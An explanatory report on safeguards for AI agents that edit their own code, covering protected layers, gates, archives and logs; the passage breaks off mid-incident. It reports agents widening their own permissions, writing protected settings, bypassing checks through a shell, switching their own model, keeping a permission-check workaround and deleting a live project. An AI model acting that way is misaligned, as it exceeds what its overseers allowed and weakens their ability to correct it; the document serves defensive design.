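# Version Archives, Adversarial Review and Append-Only Records for AI Systems That Change Their Own Code

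## Self-modifying AI systems and the safeguards placed around them

A self-modifying AI system is one that can change the program, prompts, settings or model it will later run on. Most current examples consist of a large language model and the ordinary software around it, and they rewrite the software to fix faults they meet during work, or to do the same work faster or at lower cost. Some already run in public. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that has talked with users since February 2026 while rewriting its own code.

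Engineers have mostly borrowed their safeguards from ordinary software development. They keep old versions, ask someone other than the author to look for faults, and log what happened. However, a system with access to its own files may also have access to the old versions, the reviewers' instructions and the log.

### Model, harness and agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open files or keep a record of earlier work by itself. The harness is the program around the model that builds its input, gives it tools, stores its history and carries out its actions. The model and harness together form an agent, which works in rounds. In each round, the harness sends the model an input, the model replies with a tool call (a request for an action, such as running a command), and the harness performs the action and adds the result to the history. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy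 and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "policy" for all the rules that govern this process, such as which tools exist and how much of the history is included in the model's input. These rules are stored in files of code and text.

An agent that can edit a customer's source files can edit its own with the same tools. When it finds waste or a fault in its past work, it reads the relevant part of the harness, writes a change and requests a build, which turns the edited files into a program that can run. The old process stops and the new one starts, and the model then works from input prepared by code that it wrote. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, point out that restarting discards everything the process held in memory, including open connections and half-finished computations, and that rebuilding this state takes seconds to minutes. An agent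 that restarts after every small edit would spend much of its time out of service.

With coding agents it is easy to confuse a change to the agent with a change to the program the agent is working on. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, separate the two by writing the agent's reusable configuration at round $t$ as

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ stands for assets such as memory, skills and tools, $H_t$ for the architecture (the harness and the workflow), and $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters. Repairing a customer's failing test leaves all three alone. A self-modification starts when an update mechanism $U$ takes the record of past actions $\tau_t$ and the feedback $f_t$ and proposes a new configuration:

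$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t).$$

The tilde marks a candidate. A gate is a check, outside the system's control, that a change must pass before it takes effect. If the candidate passes, it becomes $A_{t+1}$; otherwise $A_t$ stays in service.

### What a system can change

The smallest edits change prompts, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Larger edits change tools, which are small programs that the model can call and that the agent can write or improve one at a time. Core code is the part of the harness that runs the rounds, handles the history and starts the tools, so editing it affects everything the agent does. Zhou and colleagues order changes roughly this way, from assets through architecture to the model itself, and observe that a deeper change influences more decisions and is harder to connect with a particular result or to reverse.

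The choice of model does not fit neatly on that scale, since changing it may take only one line in a settings file but can have large effects. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that pointing the harness at another provider's model can expand what the agent can do, alter which requests it refuses and multiply its cost, all without changing the interface. They treat such a switch as a configuration change that needs an audit.

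Most documented self-modifying systems do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. *HarnessX* (2026) defines the whole research area as improvement without retraining the underlying model, and traces its path from prompts to memory to full harness code. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists several methods that do update weights during use, based on reinforcement learning or self-correction training, but it separates them from agents that carry everything they have learned in the harness. One reason for the split is that training a model takes so much computation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leaves them out for this reason.

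Fixed weights make the safeguards much easier to build. A harness edit is a diff between two sets of text files, which a reviewer can read and an archive can store in little space. Learned changes may spread across a model's parameters, and Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that this makes an unsafe effect hard to trace or to remove on its own. So experience with harness edits is a poor guide to what would happen with a system that retrains itself.

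### Why a self-edit needs more care than an ordinary update

A faulty edit to a self-modifying agent may break the program that would have repaired it, whereas a faulty update to a word processor doesn't affect the installer, the backup or the engineers who can fix it. Krentsel and colleagues use the term fate-sharing for the risk that one faulty edit can disable both the agent and the logic it would use to diagnose the fault. The edit can also erase the history and memory the agent would have used to learn what went wrong. Even an agent that survives an edit may be stuck because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it can no longer modify itself if it has lost the ability to edit code.

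Fate-sharing also occurs in operating systems, where a bad update can break the updater too. Many computers keep a separate recovery partition for this reason. But these updates arrive at intervals and go through a vendor first, whereas Shi and colleagues expect future harnesses to modify themselves continuously while serving requests, with little or no human oversight.

Changes also build on one another. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same workaround for bypassing a permission check. One agent uses it once and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and applies it in later workflows, and a model trained on those workflows may also learn to use it. The original fault was the same in both cases, but it became consequential because of how the second agent selected and kept it.

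The effect is stronger when the system edits the process it uses to change itself. An unsafe skill affects the tasks that call it, whereas a looser procedure for admitting skills affects many later updates, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems (2026)* states formally that the function that turns one version of the agent into the next is, in general, partly a component of the agent it transforms. When an edit changes that function, tests designed for the old version may miss what the new one produces.

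An agent with write access to its own repository may also be able to rewrite the rule that decides whether its changes are accepted, which a programmer submitting a change in a well-run software team cannot do. Razzhigaev and colleagues include tests, review rules and recovery paths, as well as the more obvious prompts and tools, among the parts of a system where a self-edit affects security. An agent can weaken these safeguards without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent asked to make the build faster could do so by deleting the slowest test.

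### From proof to testing

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) is an early answer to these problems and the most demanding one. It describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program $p$. One part of $p$ deals with the outside world, and another, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program $p$ itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

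$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ the last step of the machine's life, and $\mu$ a probability distribution, possibly unknown, over how the environment reacts. The searcher generates pairs of a rewriting program and a proof until it finds a proof that running the paired program now gives higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is. The machine then runs that program.

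The value of leaving $p$ as it is already includes every alternative that the search could still find, because an unchanged $p$ would go on searching. A rewrite that is better than waiting is therefore better than those alternatives too. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that each such rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the resources and the initial search strategy. The same reasoning addresses the worry that one change might lead to a destructive one later, because the proof must account for all the future self-changes that the present one makes possible.

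Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed so that no part of the system needs protection from the rest. Schmidhuber considers it an advantage that the machine contains no unmodifiable software. It can rewrite even its proof searcher if a proof supports the change. The design relies on proof where later engineers use locked files and outside reviewers.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A real machine must also ignore improvements it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. Usefulness is defined by the utility function that someone wrote. In an environment that rewards repeating one action forever, Schmidhuber remarks, the machine may delete most of its software,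 including its proof searcher.

For agents built on language models, it is out of reach to prove that a change will help, at least for most changes anyone would want to make. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an extra tool, whose effect depends on the model's training and on the task, even when it seems bound to help. A testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system tests each new version on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of the agents it produces. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent (2026)* describes how empirical validation replaced proof and how a later system, Hyperagents, made the modification procedure itself editable. The range of editable code has grown back towards what Schmidhuber imagined, but without the proof that justified it.

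Testing changes and undoing them predates the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber describes earlier practical work with a "success-story algorithm", which let a learning program modify itself and then undid changes that had not led to faster reward. Today's systems are closer to that method than to the Gödel machine. The program under test computed when the test would run, a weakness that still matters.

### Three safeguards and four controls

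Without a proof, some bad changes will get through, so developers need ways to catch most of them, recover from the rest and know afterwards what happened. A version archive stores earlier complete versions of the system, each of which can be inspected and run again. It makes rollback possible, which means returning an earlier version to service. In adversarial review, people or models that did not write the change try to find reasons to reject it. An append-only record is a log that accepts new entries but provides no way to alter or remove old ones. Many logs called append-only are really tamper-evident, which is a weaker property because entries can still be altered later, although someone who checks can detect the change.

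These mechanisms need rules about who holds which powers. In their September 2026 survey, Gong and colleagues describe four controls, beginning with modification boundaries, which fix which components a system may change and who may widen that permission. For instance, a coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to modify the security tests or extend its own permissions. Gong and colleagues draw a similar boundary around information, because untrusted material that reaches the agent's memory can shape later updates without any edit to the code. In both cases, the affected component must not be able to override the control.

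Pre-commit gating, the survey's term for checks before commitment, keeps a candidate modification apart from the running system until someone has assessed it. The candidate can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything outside, or in shadow execution alongside the live version. The assessment should also cover whatever depends on the changed part, because a modification that is safe alone may be unsafe in combination.

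Gong and colleagues treat passing such a check as evidence, not permission, and leave the decision to an authority independent of whoever proposed the change. They caution that a different verifier is not independent if it shares the author's blind spots, a concern that applies directly when one model reviews another. If the candidate alters the evaluators or the update procedure, an authority that the candidate could not modify or replace must approve the change.

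The remaining control combines lineage with recovery. Lineage is the record of which version was made from which. The survey recommends that every accepted update link to its source, the evidence for it, its verifier, any change in permissions and whatever came to depend on it. These links are needed because removing a bad change may leave in place other changes derived from it, such as skills built from a faulty skill. Recovery therefore means finding the derived versions, isolating or rechecking them, and watching for the fault to return.

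Each mechanism supports only some of these controls. An archive and a record both serve lineage and recovery. Adversarial review provides evidence before a change is committed, but it adds little if the agent can commit the change over the reviewers' objections. All of them depend on the modification boundary, since an archive that the agent can overwrite, or a log that it can truncate, protects against accidents elsewhere in the system but not against the agent's own edits. Gong and colleagues present the controls as principles whose effectiveness depends on the threat and on whether the boundaries can be enforced. They also want changes with wider reach, such as edits to a shared component or an evaluator, to face stronger checks than isolated local ones.

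### An invented example: version 41 proposes version 42

In this invented example, version 41 of an agent maintains a small company's software. Its harness stores every tool call and its result, and sends this history to the model in each round. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, so a long history is expensive.

Version 41 reviews its own costs, finds that old tool output makes up much of what it sends, and proposes version 42, which adds a function that trims the history before storing it. Token use falls by 30%. But the function keeps only the calls that returned a usable result. Failed calls leave no entry or error message, and nothing in the history shows that they are missing. The proposal's description mentions the trimming and the saving but not the dropped calls, because version 41 did not detect that the function removes them.

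Version 42 builds, starts and handles routine work at lower cost. Later, though, the model reruns a command that failed an hour earlier because it finds no record of the failure, or it reports a job as finished when one of the steps never succeeded. An engineer who opens the history to find out why sees only successes.

In one experiment by Krentsel and colleagues, an agent made a similar edit to its own harness, so that the model's input retained only four summaries of earlier turns. The full history remained in storage that the agent could not edit. Version 41, however, keeps only one copy of the history, and version 42 trims it.

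## Separating what the system may edit from what it may not

An engineer could still have found the failed calls if version 41 had kept its history in a protected layer, meaning code and data that the system can use but has no permission to edit. Developers have to decide where that layer ends before they can rely on an archive, a review or a test.

An agent can cross this boundary without intending to escape it. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent that lacked write access to its user's home directory. When the user wanted a file there, the agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations, which nobody had asked it to do, and then created the file.

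### Abilities, reach and enforcement

The agent in that incident ran on Dispach, a runtime that describes each agent in one settings file and gives the agent a tool for changing it. Hossain and Mahmud sort the settings into three classes. Capability settings determine what the agent may do, such as which tools it has and when scheduled jobs run. Scope settings determine where it may act and who may reach it, and include the writable directories and the list of people allowed to message it. Gate settings, such as the list of forbidden commands, control the enforcement itself. Under their rule, the agent may change only capability settings.

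The tool rejects scope changes requested in conversation, even by the owner, because it cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger writing through a chat channel. To widen the scope, the owner has to edit the file by hand.

Writing the prohibition into the agent's prompt would be simpler, and Hossain and Mahmud tested how well that works. They gave a frontier model requests that either named a protected setting or described a goal most directly reached by changing one. With no defence, the model saved a protected value on 25 of 72 requests. For instance, when a user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, the model opened the agent's interface to the local network in five of six runs.

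A prompt that listed the protected settings by name stopped all 36 requests that used those names. Without it, the model complied with 17. The prompt made no difference on requests that only described a goal, where the model complied with 10 of 36, against 8 without it. A prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped the goal requests but did not stop those that named a setting. With both texts in the prompt, the model still made some protected writes.

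The alternative was a check in the settings tool's code that refuses any attempt to write a protected value. Two models tried to write one in 65 of 167 cases, and none reached the file. The repeated runs used few distinct wordings, so the rate of attempts is only a rough estimate. The blocking doesn't depend on which wordings were sampled, because the code refuses every such write.

### Which parts belong on which side

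The agent's tools, prompts and memory rules can mostly stay editable, since most of the improvement comes from changing them, but an edit to a tool should not widen what the tool may access. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for agents that evolve while running, handles this by checking permissions when an operation runs, in a layer below the tools and skills that the agent can rewrite. An agent could then write a better function for sending files and still be unable to send one to an unapproved address. Memory rules determine which parts of the history the model receives, and they are safe to edit as long as the complete history is stored elsewhere. The agent should not be able to edit the reviewers' prompts, because they are part of the gate.

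The choice of model is harder to classify. Hossain and Mahmud count model settings as a capability that the agent may change, and Krentsel and colleagues' README for Exo, the harness introduced earlier, puts model calling in the editable part. But TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test by the AI lab Irregular in which an agent asked to repair an application replaced the application's model, which also powered the agent. This was more than a change of settings, because it changed which model was doing the repair. It is safer to let the agent propose a model but run only models on a protected list. Dispach took a step in this direction in October 2026, when its developers added the model provider's address to the settings that the agent cannot change.

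The same reasoning applies to a model that edits its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% with its best edit. Nobody has independently replicated the result yet, but the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

An agent may be allowed to add tests, since it is well placed to write one when it meets a new failure, but it should not be able to delete or loosen existing tests. Krentsel and colleagues suggest this division for future versions of Exo, in which the agent would propose tests and an independent authority would approve any change to the acceptance criteria.

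The system should not be able to edit any part of its scorers, the programs or models that grade a candidate. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lets an agent revise its operating rules when recorded evidence supports the revision, but it assumes that the agent is not adversarial and offers no defence against one that manipulates the scorer. Anyone who deploys such a system must protect the scorer by other means.

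*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) enforces this separation by allowing only one coordinating agent to run evaluations, write files and apply approved changes. That agent also holds the scorecard and the fixed division of the data into training and test cases. The models that diagnose faults and draft edits have no tools. Since the coordinator is itself an agent, the protection comes from the deterministic checks that developers can place at this single point.

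Credentials, such as the keys to paid services, should also stay outside the editable part. Exo stores them apart from the files in the sandbox, but a tool with permission to read a key could still copy it into the model's input. Settings that point to a credential need protection too. When a user of Dispach mentioned that a secrets manager supplied the access token under a different name, the model redirected the setting in all six runs in which the prompt specifically forbade this.

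Spending limits raise a problem that appears only when a system has more than one version. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, imagine an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. Each successor is acceptable by itself, and if each inherits its parent's permission, the two can spend 200. Their remedy is a ledger outside the agents that divides what remains instead of copying it. If the parent has $r$ units left and its $k$ successors receive $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, the ledger requires

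$$b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_k \leq r.$$

The ledger also has to stay accurate when an engineer restores an older version. Suppose that version 43 has spent 90 of its 100 units when an engineer restores version 42. If the balance were stored among version 42's files, it would return to its earlier value and the agent could spend the same money again. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a restored version as a new one, even when its files are identical to the old ones, and do not refund money already spent.

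Dividing permissions can also fail if one successor keeps the right to read private data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside the company. Together they could send out private data, which nobody authorised. The ledger therefore has to approve the whole operation, including the data and its destination, rather than each half separately.

The agent should be able to read the logs and the version archive, since it learns from both, but only protected code should write to them. That code can add a new entry or version at the agent's request and reject changes to old ones. By definition, the agent must not control the gate or the evidence the gate relies on. Zhu and Wang point out that the candidate may control several certifiers with different names, so they judge independence by who controls each certifier.

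The stop command must work without the agent's cooperation. If the agent's own process has to handle the command, it won't work when that process hangs, and an edit elsewhere in the harness could remove it by accident. The command should therefore run in a separate process that can end the agent's process.

### Exo's two contracts

Krentsel and colleagues formalize this kind of division in Exo, which has a protected layer and an editable program called the executor. They compare the two to an operating system's kernel and the programs that run on it. The protected layer holds the history, a versioned store for saved files and memory, the credentials, the interface to the sandbox, and a gate called the guardian. The executor contains nearly everything else, including tools, prompts, and the rules for when and how the agent tries to improve itself. The Infinity Machine, another self-modifying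 system, is divided into a kernel and a genome.

The executor's source code appears as files in the sandbox, where the agent can edit it without changing the running program. For an edit to take effect, the agent has to request a replacement. The guardian then builds the candidate and decides whether to activate it.

Krentsel and colleagues write the state of the system at step $t$ as

$$s_t = (d_t, e_t, \pi_t).$$

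Here $d_t$ is the durable data, which includes the history, memory and saved files. The sandbox $e_t$ contains working files, installed software and running processes, while $\pi_t$ identifies the active executor and its configuration. When the executor chooses an operation $a_t$, the protected mechanism $K$ carries it out and produces the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = K(s_t, a_t).$$

The storage contract concerns the history. If $H(d)$ is the history contained in the durable data, the contract requires

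$$H(d_t) \preceq H(d_{t+1}),$$

where $\preceq$ means "is a prefix of". The old history must appear unchanged and in the same order at the start of the new one. If the history consists of the records A, B and C, the next step may leave it alone or extend it to A, B, C, D. It may not produce A, C, D, which is what version 42 would do if B were a failed call. Memory and saved files follow a looser rule. Their current contents can change, but Exo must keep the earlier versions.

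The replacement contract governs the active program. The guardian is a function $G$ that takes the current state and a candidate $\pi'$ and returns 1 or 0. When the agent requests a replacement,

$$G(s_t, \pi') = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_{t+1} = \pi', \qquad G(s_t, \pi') = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t.$$

The old program stays in use if a candidate is rejected. If the candidate is accepted, it starts with the same durable data and sandbox as the old program, and Exo adds the replacement to the history.

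Neither contract restricts what happens inside the sandbox, where the agent can delete its working files or break its installed software. Krentsel and colleagues accept this because the agent needs a place to work, and because Exo can restore sandboxes separately from code and data.

### The proof and what it takes for granted

The contracts describe single steps, but an agent may replace its executor many times. Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that the history survives any finite number of operations and replacements. The proof assumes that the initial state satisfies the storage contract, that every operation on protected state goes through $K$, and that $K$ permits only operations that preserve the contract.

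1. At the start, the history is intact by assumption.
2. Suppose that it is still intact after $t$ steps, so that every record made so far is in its place.
3. The next operation can reach the history only through $K$, and $K$ either leaves the history alone or adds to its end. Every existing record therefore remains in place after step $t+1$.
4. A replacement of the executor is one of these operations, so the new program inherits the complete history too.
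5. Since the history is intact at the start and each step keeps it intact, it is intact after any finite number of steps.

The argument holds however the executor chooses its edits, whether the agent is clumsy or hostile. This is a much stronger result than any test of the agent's behaviour could give.

A similar argument applies to the guardian. Suppose the first executor has some property $C$, and the guardian returns 1 only for candidates that have it. At each step Exo either keeps the current executor or installs a candidate that passed, so every executor has $C$ when it starts running.

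The induction is simple, but its assumptions are harder to meet. One is that every access passes through the protected check, a requirement known as complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 as a principle of computer security, and Hossain and Mahmud cite them for the ideas behind their own check. If an agent can open the database file that contains the history, it can delete records without calling $K$, and the proof no longer applies. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that direct storage access or an unrestricted administrator's right to delete would have this effect. According to them, Exo's development configuration, which leaves much of the system writable, does not enforce the restriction, so the guarantee does not hold there.

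Dispach's check is part of its settings tool, so an agent with a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, can bypass the check by rewriting the settings file directly. The agent is allowed to turn on the shell itself, because this counts as a change of capability. In the version that Hossain and Mahmud measured, such a change took effect only at the next start. Since the public release, an agent can turn on the shell and rewrite the file in the same session, and they warn that anyone relying on the check must not give the agent a shell. Coding agents are of little use without one, so their protection has to come from the operating system or a separate machine.

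The assumption about $K$ itself is also demanding. The proof assumes that the relevant parts of Exo's core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, work as described, but the runtime has about 20,000 lines of code and the README calls the project "early software". A bug in the storage code could break the contract even if the agent edited nothing.

The guardian argument is only as strong as the property the guardian checks. By default, Exo's guardian checks that the candidate builds, so $C$ means little more than "this program compiled when Exo installed it". Version 42 would pass. The README makes approvals one of the executor's tasks, so an executor that skipped every request for human approval would also pass. Krentsel and colleagues state that a successful build guarantees neither correct work nor improvement, and suggest that later guardians could have a language model inspect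 the change, try the candidate in a copy of the environment, or ask a person to approve it.

Preserving the history also doesn't keep the agent running. If a new executor builds and then hangs, every record is safe and both contracts hold, but the agent does no work. Exo has a rollback function, but the agent cannot request a rollback because the executor that would send the request has hung. Someone or something outside the executor must have the authority to stop the executor and start a replacement.

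### What Exo's experiments measured

Most of the experiments compare Exo with a control that starts from the same policy but cannot edit it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests across nine applications, Exo learned from 50 tasks with feedback and then attempted 100 related tasks without it. Exo and the control both passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks, but Exo's model cost per task was 61% lower, at \$0.141 against \$0.359. Part of the saving came from a tool that fetched the documentation for several applications in one call. Including the cost of learning, Exo's total cost was 43% lower.

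SREGym tests how well agents diagnose faults in running services. After learning from 21 incidents, Exo handled 20 unseen ones at 35% lower cost, and its median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds. The agent had built a tool to collect the usual evidence in one step and had then revised it five times.

Self-editing did not always help. In an online game where the goal was to complete as many quests as possible and each quest needed different steps, Exo cost more per point than two ordinary coding agents. A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, made few edits on AppWorld and didn't reuse the tools it created.

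These results show that an agent can make useful changes without being able to alter its history or guardian. They measure efficiency, but not how often the protected layer stopped a harmful edit or whether any agent tried to get around it. Hossain and Mahmud give an example from their own work of why this matters. In three runs of a test with hostile web pages, their gate let no harmful action through, but the models had not attempted any, so the gate was never invoked. A comparable test of Exo would have to count attempts to alter the history or bypass the guardian, and include candidates that build correctly but do harm.

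### How large the protected layer should be

Exo's core runtime has about 20,000 lines of code, while its starting policy has only about 1,000. Krentsel and colleagues still call the protected core minimal because it settles few choices about how the agent should work. Much of its code is needed just to store a history reliably, which involves few such choices. They take the idea from exokernels, experimental operating systems of the 1990s that protected the hardware and left nearly every other decision to the programs running on top of them.

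The main argument for a small protected layer is that an agent cannot improve what it cannot edit. *HyperAgents* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier self-improving systems, in which people wrote the improvement procedure and the agent could not change it. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero outside programming unless someone adjusted it by hand. With an editable procedure, the system's score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710, above an established baseline of 0.630. The evolutionary process and its archive stayed fixed even in this system.

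The larger the protected layer, the more defects the agent may be unable to fix. Dispach had a defect in the code that assembles the model's input. After the first tool call, the user's message appeared below the actions the agent had taken in response, and one model often told users that it had made the change before they asked. An agent that could edit only its settings could not repair this. In Exo, that code is part of the executor, where the agent could have fixed it. When Dispach's developers corrected the order and four default settings, one model's pass rate on a benchmark rose from 70% to 94%, though they did not measure how much of the gain came from correcting the order.

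The argument for a larger protected layer is that developers tend to discover too late what they should have protected. Dispach's check covered six settings when Hossain and Mahmud measured it in September 2026. By the end of October it covered nine categories, including the owner's connected accounts and the choice of which skills may run code. Hossain and Mahmud's tool limits the damage from such omissions by rejecting changes to any setting that is not on a permitted list, so a new setting stays protected until a developer adds it to the list. This default is harder to apply to an agent that edits its own source code, because a single function may both format a message and decide who receives it.

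*Agent libOS* protects more than Exo does. It checks each operation against the agent's permissions, separately controls where data may go, and keeps durable evidence of both. These checks limit the harm from a bad edit that has already passed the gate. Exo's contracts are mostly not designed to do this. However, the added checks also give developers more code to get right and more rules to maintain.

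For most systems, the protected layer should include at least the history, archive, credentials, scorers, gate, stop command, spending ledger and list of approved models. The last two are easy to leave out because they look like ordinary settings. Tools, prompts and context assembly can remain editable if the gate examines what they do. Each part that developers make editable gives the gate more to examine, so a smaller protected layer needs a more thorough gate. Exo's default protected layer is small, but its gate checks only the build.

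## Archiving the running version before a rebuild

Version 42 from the invented example would pass a gate that checks only the build. An engineer who later finds the failed calls missing will need a complete copy of version 41 to restore it. A rebuild often destroys the only copy by replacing the old files with new ones. Developers can prevent this by having protected code block every rebuild until it has stored the running version and successfully started the stored copy.

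### The procedure

1. Stop writes. The harness suspends its current job, saves whatever exists only in working memory and accepts no new requests. Otherwise the copying program might read the settings before an edit and the memory file after it, and store a combination that never ran.
2. List every part that the version needs in order to run. This list is the manifest. Protected code should compile it by recording which files and services the running process uses, because an agent's description of itself can be incomplete, like version 41's description of its trimming function.
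3. Hash each part. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data change.
4. Copy the parts and the manifest to storage that the system cannot delete from. Then hash the copies and compare the results with the manifest, since any difference means that a file changed or arrived damaged.
5. Start the copy in a sandbox that has no access to the original files, and have it complete a few small jobs.
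6. Rebuild. If an earlier step fails, version 41 stays in service and the rebuild waits.

A trial start is still needed when the hashes match, because matching hashes show only that the listed files arrived intact. If the manifest omits a library, every hash will match and the copy still won't run. The sandbox has to exclude the original files because the copy could otherwise load the missing library from its old location and start normally. The trial copy also needs stand-ins for email, payments and other outside services, or two copies of version 41 might answer the same customer.

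The archive should be on another machine or account, because a separate folder on the same machine is not safe if the agent's shell can reach it. The protected code that writes to the archive should have credentials that let it add files but not change or delete them. Someone must still be able to delete old versions, if only because archived memory can contain customers' private data. That person's credentials should never be on the agent's machine.

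The pauses add up for a system that changes itself many times a day. Many storage systems can shorten each pause by taking a snapshot, which fixes the state of all files at one moment. The agent can then resume work while the copying continues, but the archive won't include anything it learns after the snapshot.

### A manifest for version 41

The values in this sample manifest are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

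| Part | Entry for version 41 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 212 files, hash 9c41… | The harness cannot start |
| Prompts | 7 files, hash 07be… | The model receives different instructions |
| Tools | 14 tools, 5 of them written by the agent, hash d2f8… | The model calls tools that no longer exist |
| Dependencies | Copies of 63 outside libraries and the operating system image, hash 51aa… | A newer library changes or breaks a function |
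| Settings | Limits, schedules and names of credentials, hash e630… | The same code behaves differently |
| Exact model | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, hosted by Anthropic | Another model responds differently to the same prompts |
| Memory | Notes and history up to entry 18,204, hash 3b7d… | The agent repeats mistakes it had learned to avoid |
| Tests | 340 tests with version 41's results, hash a915… | Nobody can tell whether a restored copy works as before |
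| Parent version | Version 40, with the hash of its manifest | Engineers cannot trace when a fault entered |

The manifest lists the credentials but leaves out the keys, because including them would create a second place to steal them from. It also leaves out the spending ledger, which belongs outside the agent's files. The memory entry preserves the failed calls up to the rebuild, but the archive cannot recover the failures that version 42 drops afterwards.

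A source code repository normally contains the code, prompts, tools and tests. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, these cover the architecture $H_t$ and some of the assets $S_t$, but not the accumulated memory or the model $\theta_t$. Some archives store only the diff between each version and its parent. This saves space, but rebuilding version 41 then requires a complete earlier version and every diff since, and losing one diff makes all later versions unrecoverable.

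Experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving coding agent, show how much an agent's performance depends on its model. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and changed only the model. The agent solved 50.0% of tasks with its original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

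An old version's advantage over its predecessors can also shrink when the model changes. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent beat the starting agent by 16.5 percentage points with o3-mini, the model used to select it. The lead was 1.3 points with one Claude model and 1.2 with another. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The gains did stay positive, but an engineer who restored this agent with either Claude model would get little of the benefit it had with o3-mini.

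### When the provider retires the model

If version 41 runs on a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and the archive can store only the model's name. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Make, a service for building automations, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that existing automations using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would return errors after that date. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists a tentative retirement date of 30 November 2026 for the model in version 41's manifest, about 14 months after the date in the model's name.

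TecAdmin reports that Google planned to retire two Gemini 2.5 models by automatically sending requests for them to newer models from 1 December 2026. This keeps old programs running, but it is more awkward for an archive than an error would be, because the archived version starts, answers and passes a simple trial while running on a model that its developers never tested it with. An engineer could detect the substitution by repeating the archived tests and comparing the results with the stored ones.

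Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, dated 4 November 2025, deals with part of the problem. The company promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore return to service one day. Anthropic also promises to interview each model when deprecating it and to preserve a report alongside the weights.

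The commitment does not give customers access in the meantime because, Anthropic explains, the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also excludes models that the company neither released nor used significantly, and it does not mention the software needed to run the weights or the service's exact settings. An engineer restoring version 41 needs to be able to use the model that day, but the commitment only protects against its permanent loss.

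Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not commit to doing the same for every later model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the original promise as a first step but wanted practical ways to keep some access to older models.

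The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), also known as Claude Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic has since retired. Researchers can still read the agents' code, but they can no longer repeat the runs through Anthropic's ordinary service.

A company that must reproduce old behaviour can choose a model with published weights and archive those too, if it is willing to pay for the hardware and perhaps use a weaker model. For a hosted model, the manifest should include any announced retirement date, so that someone can test version 41 with a replacement while the original is still available for comparison. Version 41 with a different model is a new version and needs its own archive entry.

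### A history stored beside the files it should protect

Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their files, keeps its local history in a folder inside the project. In a 2026 Reddit post that is no longer on the site, a developer reported that an agent had deleted a project and its Git history together. The account is unverified.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how the developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was to work on copies and leave the live files alone. It made ten repairs without problems. For the last one, it had to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project, and began by clearing out the old one. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live project.

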